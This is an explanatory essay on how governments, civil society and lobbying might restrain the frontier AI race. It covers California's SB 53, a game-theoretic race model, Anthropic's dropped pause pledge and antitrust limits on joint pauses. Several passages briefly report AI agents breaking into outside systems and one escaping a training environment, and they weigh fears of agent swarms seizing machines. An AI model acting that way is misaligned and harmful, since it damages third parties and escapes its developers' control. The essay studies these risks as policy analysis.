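# Governments, civil society and corporate lobbying in the effort to restrain the AI race

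## The AI race and the actors who might restrain it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the term also covers the few companies that build them. Those companies compete in an AI race, a contest between companies or states in which each fears that going slower or more carefully will let a rival win. Several of them also say publicly that the technology could do catastrophic harm. In September 2026 Anthropic, one of the two leading American developers, was preparing to sell shares to the public. It warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

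Companies that say AI is dangerous and keep building it have provoked a political argument about who, if anyone, could make them slow down. Many people think only governments can, and that governments will act only under pressure from organised citizens. Others think the companies can manage the danger themselves, or that slowing down would give control of the technology to someone worse.

The current AI race began in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Turning points since then include a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, the safety promises American companies made to the Biden administration that July, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 and California's frontier AI law of September 2025. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside computer systems. Anthropic's chief executive called for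 slower development that September, the White House reached an accord with the companies at the end of the month, and the midterm elections followed in November.

### Frontier AI and its builders

Frontier AI is defined either by capability or by computing power. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by a group of Chinese and foreign authors, defines it by what a model can do, with no fixed threshold, so the definition shifts as the technology advances. It also includes agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, and robots that run on such models. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, from the American think tank Third Way, explains that lawmakers mostly use computing power instead because they want a threshold that a company can check in advance.

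California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer of such models that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year counts as a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. A compute threshold is simple to apply, but it can become outdated, because a more efficient training method may put a dangerous model below the threshold. The legislature anticipated this problem and told a state agency to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It also acknowledged that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks.

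The Campaign Legal Center, in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as the chief rivals. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, also compete. Nvidia, which makes the chips, and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, which provide funding, have a stake in the same growth. In late September 2026, Basu reported, OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic was laying out a path to more than $2 trillion.

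Besides the United States, China matters most at the frontier. Its developers include Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax, whose staff all contributed to the World Internet Conference study, so Chinese companies are discussing the risks as well as racing. In Washington, the rivalry with China is an argument against slowing down. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) describes a president who fears that tighter safety rules would give China an edge, while some of the most powerful AI developers ask for more time.

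### What restraint can mean

People who agree that the AI race needs restraining often want different measures, the mildest of which is disclosure. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it finds an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's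 control. The act doesn't let officials block a release, and a company that publishes an alarming assessment still complies if it follows its own framework.

Testing requires someone to examine the model itself. Evaluators probe it for dangerous abilities, and a "red team" looks for weaknesses and ways to misuse it. Where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference paper calls for companies to do this before deployment, with capability thresholds fixed in advance and some means of shutting the system down. Much depends on who employs the testers and what they can see. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). These would be outside staff from groups such as the testing organisation METR, with roughly an employee's access, who could check the training process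 as well as the finished model. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Licensing requires a developer to get an agency's permission before proceeding, and the agency can revoke that permission. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate committee for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Wheeler, 2023, *The three challenges of AI regulation*).

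Amodei prefers what he calls pacing. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added speed limits to this proposal to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build the next generation of AI systems.

A pause would temporarily stop the training of more capable models. In March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to develop such models first. A ban would go further, forbidding a class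 of systems outright or until developers met some condition, such as showing that they could control what they built.

Most of these measures concern the development of AI rather than its use. A government can forbid hospitals to let a model make certain kinds of decision, and can then inspect them. Koonin argues in a paper for the Hoover Institution that limiting which models exist is much harder, because the knowledge is public, the computing power is for sale and no single jurisdiction can constrain what capabilities exist. This is a serious objection to a pause in one country, but a weaker one to rules for the few firms that can afford frontier training. The computing power is also not for sale to everyone. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so. But export controls slow only one competitor, so they help the United States compete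 at least as much as they restrain the race.

### Voluntary commitments and binding rules

Almost any of these measures can rest on a law or on a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise by a company that no law enforces. In July 2023, seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made such promises to the White House. Some of the promises called for outside oversight of commercial AI systems, but O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press pointed out that they gave no detail on who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable. AGORA, an archive of AI law, lists the enacting body of *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) as "a private-sector company" rather than a government. The White House accord of September 2026, which Trump called "morally binding", is also a voluntary commitment.

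Most AI risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to write some of it into law, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

A binding rule is a legal requirement backed by a body that can check compliance and punish breaches. California's SB 53 qualifies because the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish the required documents, misleads the public about its risks, hides an incident or breaks its own framework. A court can then impose a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer that counts as "large", so any deterrent effect probably comes more from the lawsuit and the publicity than from the fine.

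SB 53 also shows how a promise can become a legal requirement. The legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and it made publication mandatory. A company can no longer quietly abandon its framework, but it still writes the framework itself and may change it materially if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Companies, governments and civil society

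The companies have the most direct power over AI development. They choose what to train, how fast to go and when to release, and they know things about their models that outsiders would struggle to learn without their cooperation. Any one of them could hold back a model, but its rivals could still release theirs. An agreement among all of them to slow down might be illegal, because competition law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to limit output. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

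Governments can compel the release of documents, levy fines, require licences, ban products and negotiate with other governments. In the United States, the federal government and the states share this power unequally, because federal law can override state law on the same subject, which is known as preemption. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Governments lack speed, and often expertise. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likens political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A World Internet Conference assessment of 24 countries found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge,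 who co-led that programme, told the *New York Times* that "there are no adults in this room" (quoted in Parekh, *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, 2026). A government may also not want to slow its companies down, particularly if it believes it is in a race with China.

Civil society covers organised groups outside government and business, such as advocacy groups, unions, churches, professional bodies and local campaigns. They can inform, persuade, sue and mobilise, but they cannot give orders, so they succeed only by influencing someone who can. In California they persuaded the legislature to pass SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. A large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups also supported it, as did Anthropic.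 Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under the act, so a group that discovers a violation can only report it and wait for the Attorney General to respond.

Public opinion gives these groups some support, though not always the kind they need. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Most gave environmental and quality-of-life reasons, which are quite different from a fear of losing control of frontier models.

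### Lobbying and regulatory capture

Lobbying is paid or organised contact with officials to influence law, regulation or government decisions. SB 53 drew heavy lobbying. Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it, which is a way to open negotiations. Advocacy groups also lobby, and Anthropic sided with them on this bill, so the industry is not a single lobby with a single aim.

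In the United States, companies and their owners can also spend on elections, usually through super PACs and dark money groups. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. A dark money group is a nonprofit that spends on politics without disclosing its donors. The Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter rules on such spending, found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups of both kinds ahead of the 2026 midterms.

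Regulatory capture is regulation, or an absence of regulation, that serves the regulated industry instead of the public. For example, the largest developers might help write licence conditions so expensive that only they can meet them. The rules would look strict but would mainly keep out competitors. An industry that spends enough to ensure that no rule passes has also captured its regulator. An accusation of capture is hard to prove, because a company that sincerely wants strict rules and one that wants to shut out rivals may ask for the same law. Amodei writes that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation has drawn this accusation, along with accusations of hype and "doomerism".

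### The questions in dispute

Commentators disagree about whether restraint must come from outside the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but noted that Amodei's own company was winning that race and concluded that society should stop entrusting him with so much power. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) makes the milder case that self-regulation can work only if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight. City Journal published the opposite view, that self-regulation is the path with "the best prospect for sensible measures".

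A separate dispute is over whether the companies' messages and money have prevented outside restraint. The complaint about messages, known as the distraction argument, is that talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention and political effort away from regulating AI companies now. The complaint about money is more familiar from other industries, and the Campaign Legal Center compares the AI companies' spending with earlier spending by oil, pharmaceutical and cryptocurrency firms. Either complaint could be right without the other, but critics making either one have to account for the possibility that the companies believe their own warnings.

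*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) describes American leaders as switching between active promotion of AI and either industry self-regulation or strict approval before release. It calls on Congress to end these swings with a statute that gives civil society a say.

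## Why companies in a race do not restrain themselves

The case for outside restraint holds even if the companies are careful and honest. A careful company that fears a careless rival has a reason to cut its own precautions, and the rival then has a reason to cut further. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published in the journal *AI and Society* (Bostrom, 2016), presents this argument as a small mathematical model. The model is crude, but it can be used to calculate how much a race reduces safety and how many racers a rule must cover to restore it.

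### A model of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ (mu). Each also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works safely with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

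A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e, for enmity, is what the team loses when a rival wins. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The number μ is the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. If μ is small, the teams differ little in skill, so skipping precautions can easily decide the race.

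Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then face the same choice, so in equilibrium they pick the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than losing to a rival, is worth s·e to it, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε·s·e/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut has added ε to the chance of disaster. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. Teams stop adjusting when the gain equals the cost:

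s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(n·e)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. At any safety level above this equilibrium, a team gains by cutting precautions, and at any level below it, a team gains by adding them.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 0.2, and the risk is 80%. In the two-team race, each team has an even chance of winning and then an even chance of success, so its expected value is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would expect 0.5. But if only one did, the other would do best by cutting its own level to about 0.82, so neither team can secure the better outcome alone. When enmity falls to e = 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and five choose s = 0.4.

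### A safety floor, and who is under it

Now suppose a law forbids any team to choose a safety level below 0.9. Every team would like to go lower, so they all choose exactly 0.9. The risk falls to 10%, whether there are two teams or five, and no team's chance of winning changes. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to follow it alone.

Armstrong and colleagues do not calculate what happens when one team is exempt from the minimum safety level, but their assumptions are enough to do so. In a race of two, the exempt team does best at a safety level of about 0.75. It wins about 64% of the time, and the risk of disaster doubles to about 20%. In a race of five, the exempt team does best at about 0.55, wins about 55% of the time and raises the risk to about 29%. The teams that obey the minimum are less likely to win, which gives them a strong reason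 to demand the same exemption, and if they all get it, the minimum no longer applies to anyone.

In the same calculation, a promise made by one company works differently from a rule that some companies break. If one company out of five keeps to a safety level of 0.9 and the other four do as they like, those four race one another at a level of about 0.25. The careful company then wins about one time in a thousand, and its promise makes hardly anyone safer.

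| Who keeps safety at 0.9 or above | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 80% |
| One team | 20% | 75% |
| All but one | 20% | 29% |
| Everyone | 10% | 10% |

When many companies are racing, one company's promise of restraint removes very little of the danger because it binds only that company. A rule that covers all but one of them still removes most of the danger. A government can bind every company in its territory, and most of the leading ones are in the United States.

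### What the racers know

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can take precautions, but weak ones take risks. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, and a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions. With the importance of skill set at μ = 1 and enmity at e = 1, both kinds of knowledge raise the risk to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. When skill matters more, what the teams know makes a larger difference. At μ = 2, two teams run no risk if neither knows any capability, even its own, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if everything is public. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little.

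Frontier companies can test one another's released models, so they are probably closer to the public case than to the ignorance of 2013. This weakens the hope that disclosure alone will calm the race. An agreement to slow down needs shared measurements so that each company can check that the others are complying, but without an agreement, companies can use the same measurements to see how close their rivals are.

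### What the model leaves out

The race in the model happens once and has one winner. Real companies release new AI systems every few months, copy one another and sometimes learn from accidents short of disaster. The model also assumes that every team is equally hostile and knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. A company that underestimates the danger would take even fewer precautions.

Nobody in the model represents the public. The teams weigh their own success against a disaster, and people who would suffer from the disaster without sharing in the success have no say. Wheeler raises a similar concern in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, which stresses that AI labs need to make decisions in the public interest. An agreement among the companies would stop them from undercutting one another, but they would still choose a level of risk that suited companies,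 and only someone answerable to the public could insist on a lower one.

The model treats safety purely as a handicap, so it leaves out the point most favourable to the companies, which is that safety may also be an advantage. Amodei makes this case in a November 2026 essay, which describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals have to match it. His example is hiring. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that after a few such conversations those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He writes that the effect works best when the responsible company is in the lead, but admits that leading also speeds up the field.

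This account is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and talented staff are useful to a company however fast it develops AI. Stopping the training of a model is a much larger sacrifice, and his own company's record on such decisions is less encouraging.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

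On 24 February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the company's promise to stop. The policy now opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap, rules for risk reports and their outside review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The additions are substantive, but none replaces a promise to stop. California's SB 53 would not have prevented the promise's removal, since it lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes and justifies the change.

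Anthropic's reasons for narrowing its safety pledge resemble those in the race model. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported, and a board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

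Anthropic made two claims. The first, that a lone pause achieves little in a crowded race, is much easier to defend, as the 75% in the table suggests. The second, that a lone pause could leave the world less safe than no pause, has no support in the model, where a company that drops back leaves one fewer serious competitor and the risk falls slightly. Anthropic's conclusion follows only if a careful company at the front does some good that it could not do from behind, by improving rivals' habits or by finding safety methods that everyone can use. That may be true of Anthropic, but any company in the race can say the same. Felstead (2026) observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each lab may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

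OpenAI's conduct is some evidence that companies in a race can stop, at least when something has gone visibly wrong. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the July 2026 incident, in which the company's agents broke into outside systems, had forced it to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI says it paused again in September, this time both training and testing of its most capable models, after an agent escaped from a training environment. But OpenAI chose when to stop and when to resume. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI now cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for shared rules.

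### What the companies ask of governments

Amodei's requests grew over 2026. For several years Anthropic had campaigned mainly for transparency laws, arguing that nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take and that a detailed law might target the wrong ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei said that period was over, citing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He asked for an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies American aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. Amodei wanted that power limited to the four dangers, with protections against political favouritism.

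By September, Amodei had bigger worries than releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, might take over enough machines to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan has three steps. First, Anthropic would immediately bring in embedded evaluators on its own, and governments should require other companies to do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

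Anthropic was willing to embed evaluators on its own, which does not in itself slow a company down. It would take the steps that do only if everyone else took them too. A sincere company in the race model would behave this way, and so would a company that wanted credit for caution while giving up little. In November, Amodei outlined a law to cover all these steps, with required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement and a general duty to pace. He said Anthropic had begun to follow parts of it voluntarily.

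Dave Karpf, the critic who had agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom, thought the plan was weak where it relied on voluntary cooperation. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argued that bank supervisors are effective because they are backed by serious government penalties, while evaluators invited by a company have no such backing. He also noted that Amodei's alarm had not led him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. This does not show that the alarm is false, which critics disagree about, but it is a fair measure of what the company will give up voluntarily.

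In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different sort of limit, which would apply across the industry and be measured by perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the words that actually come next, and models with lower perplexity tend to be more capable. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. As Constantin pointed out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check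 compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's answer of 4 December, published the company's own record on the measure, welcomed the idea of shared measurements and offered to collaborate. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saw three drawbacks in using the measure as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last two follow from how companies build models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which it learns to do in pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and rewards the model for solving problems and writing code, which the measure does not register. A company at the limit could therefore stop improving its pretraining and put its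 effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not restrict.

OpenAI wants something looser from governments than Amodei does. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, called for a mechanism to fit national and international standards together, with common measurements and incident reporting, and said the United States should lead. Such standards could become binding if legislatures adopted them. Until then, the November proposal is an offer by one company to its competitors, and by early December none of them had agreed to a limit.

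### What antitrust law lets rivals agree

Even if the companies wanted to make such a deal, American competition law might forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead thinks a court might put a joint pause in that category, because it is in form an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

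The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. If each company decides on its own to stop because of public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal pact to pause whenever any company's model fails a safety test carries the most risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a formal pact, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. But the features that make a pause credible, such as verification and a penalty for cheating, would also prove to a court that a restrictive agreement existed.

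Arguing that an agreement promotes safety might not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more receptive if the risk were catastrophic and fell on people outside any transaction, but a company would have to litigate for years to find out. If it lost, it could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

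OpenAI's proposal can be read as falling on either side of this line. In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, each lab would adopt common limits on its own, which resembles the safer case of separate decisions. Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree, and the closer their plan comes to an enforceable bargain, the more it needs a government's permission.

Governments could give that permission in several ways. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and they could issue new guidance explaining when they would weigh a safety agreement under the rule of reason. Congress could create a safe harbour, perhaps modelled on the existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, as an earlier article in Lawfare proposed. Felstead thinks the cleanest remedy is a statute ordering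 every frontier developer to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he considers it the least likely in the near term. He also warns against any general exemption from competition law for AI companies, because it could become cover for ordinary collusion.

### Private certification and the case against a central regulator

Some people accept that companies will not restrain themselves but still think a government regulator would do more harm than good. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with queues and paperwork. Fortune (2026), which reported the exchange, argued that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei replied that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as a hindrance that ends in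 regulatory capture, while people outside their circle tend to see it as a check on corporate power. He called both views too simple because everything depends on the content of the rules.

A more careful version of the objection, part of which Amodei himself grants, is that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Ball (2025) gives an example in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Several early rules defined dangerous models by characteristics such as the computing power used in training, but developers then learned to produce "reasoning" models through extra training at a later stage. Many of the thresholds did not cover these models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. Ball therefore wants to regulate companies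 instead of individual models, and doubts that one central agency would adapt fast enough.

He would have the government authorise several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods, to certify frontier developers. A company that met a body's standard would gain protection from lawsuits over what customers did with its models. Joining would be voluntary, and companies that stayed out would face the courts as they do now. The bodies would compete, with government oversight to stop them from doing so by being lenient. They could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might breach antitrust law by exchanging it directly. Amodei lists a similar arrangement, "regulatory markets", as one way to run the testing he wants, but he would make the testing compulsory.

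Certification can be optional only if the legal protection it brings is worth more to each company than leaving the scheme. In the worked example, where a safe victory is worth 1, a team that leaves the 0.9 floor while its rivals stay gains about 0.03 in a race of two and about 0.12 in a race of five. For a company that expects a valuation of $2 trillion, a gain of 0.12 comes to $240 billion, and protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse would have to be worth that much to the company most tempted to leave. Ball's scheme could do a great deal against ordinary misuse, where lawsuits are a real threat. It is weaker against a loss of control, because the protection he offers does not cover harm that a model does on its own.

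### Governments as racers

Governments compete in the AI race as well as regulate it. OpenAI said in its November statement that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, and described this as one of the ways the company views AI. In an essay on AI's "adolescence", Amodei argued, according to Semafor's summary, that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He has since asked for slower development, but in a way that preserves the American lead.

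A government that joins the race can make it worse by giving its companies money, chips and relief from rules. It may also increase the enmity between companies, since two firms that could have accepted each other's success may come to see it as a national defeat. In the model, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster in a two-team race from zero to 50%.

The case for the United States binding its own companies while Chinese ones stay free, which is usually dismissed as foolish, depends largely on whether the Chinese companies would become more careful too. In the worked example, imagine four American companies under a safety floor of 0.9 and one foreign company under none. If the foreign company responds to a more careful field by raising its own safety from 0.2 to 0.55, since it no longer has to take such large risks to win, its chance of winning rises from 20% to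 55%, which is the outcome Washington fears. But the chance that an American company wins safely also rises, from 16% to 41%, because without the floor most American victories would have ended in disaster. If the foreign company stays at 0.2, it wins 87% of the time, the risk of disaster is still 71%, and the chance of a safe American victory falls to 12%. A country can learn how its rival would respond only by watching it or negotiating with it. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei applauded in November, but a hotline falls far short of an agreed limit.

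In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI and other developers urged the US government to support an international effort to build tools that they said the world lacked for controlling the pace of AI development across all frontier companies. The government was already restraining individual companies. Fortune (2026) reported that over the previous two months the administration had restricted and selectively released frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of another after officials judged its abilities to be similar. A government can evidently stop a release even when it sees itself as being in a race. But companies cannot plan for such interventions without a published standard, and foreign rivals have no reason to adopt the same restrictions.

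## Does industry talk of AI risk distract from regulation?

Anthropic and OpenAI warn that AI could cause a catastrophe and ask for limits on it, but they continue to build it. Some critics suspect that these warnings help the companies avoid regulation. This "distraction argument" may refer to any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

### Four claims under one name

The crowding-out claim is that politicians, journalists and donors have limited attention, so the time they spend on human extinction leaves less for biased algorithms, surveillance or copyright. Because this is a claim about effects, it could be true even if every executive who warns of catastrophe is sincere.

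The advertising claim is that warning about a product's power helps to sell it. On this view, an AI clever enough to kill everybody must be clever enough to do a customer's office work. Scott Alexander describes the claim this way in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), but rejects it. Alexander writes Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many readers in the AI industry.

The barrier claim is that frightened legislators will write rules that only the largest companies can meet, a form of regulatory capture. Matthew Petti makes a related complaint in *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason. He blames the fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for decisions that make AI development more secretive and concentrate control of it.

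One claim is that talk of AI catastrophe fills the agenda with summits, research institutes and pledges that substitute for regulation, so a government can look busy without passing a law.

A critic can't easily hold all four claims at once. The barrier claim requires companies to want some kind of regulation, while the substitution claim requires them to want none. A company might ask for a licensing agency before any bill exists and then fight the bill once there is one, but anyone who accuses it of both should say which outcome it wanted. A new law on catastrophic risk would count against the substitution claim and might support the crowding-out claim.

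California's SB 53 does not fit well with the claim that AI companies support regulation as a barrier to new competitors, because Anthropic supported the bill even though its heavier duties fall on Anthropic and not on start-ups. The licensing agency that Altman requested in 2023 fits the claim better, because established companies would probably have their licences before a newcomer could apply.

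### The complaint since 2023

The worry that talk of AI risk crowds out other concerns is older than ChatGPT. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories of superintelligence, though important, might distract the public from more pressing problems. One said that such stories are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

The complaint became common in 2023. In May, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Capital Brief. In June, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulation had to solve. Deborah Raji, a researcher who studies how to audit AI, said the "sci-fi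 narrative" drew people away from tractable problems they could start on immediately.

In an editorial the same month, *Nature* concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). The editorial combined several of the claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as arguing that doomsday talk encourages nations to race, which brings the companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

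In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifted money and legislative attention. A month later Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, made much the same argument, saying he did not want "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" to crowd out nearer challenges. Meta had present harms of its own to answer for, but it was also building frontier models and stood to lose from rules on them, so the argument was already useful to a company as well as to the industry's critics.

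*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes how, by September 2026, industry insiders and political groups were promoting a cruder version of this argument, that safety concerns are a "psyop", perhaps on behalf of Big Tech. They used it to argue for leaving AI unregulated, whereas Whittaker and Raji wanted regulation.

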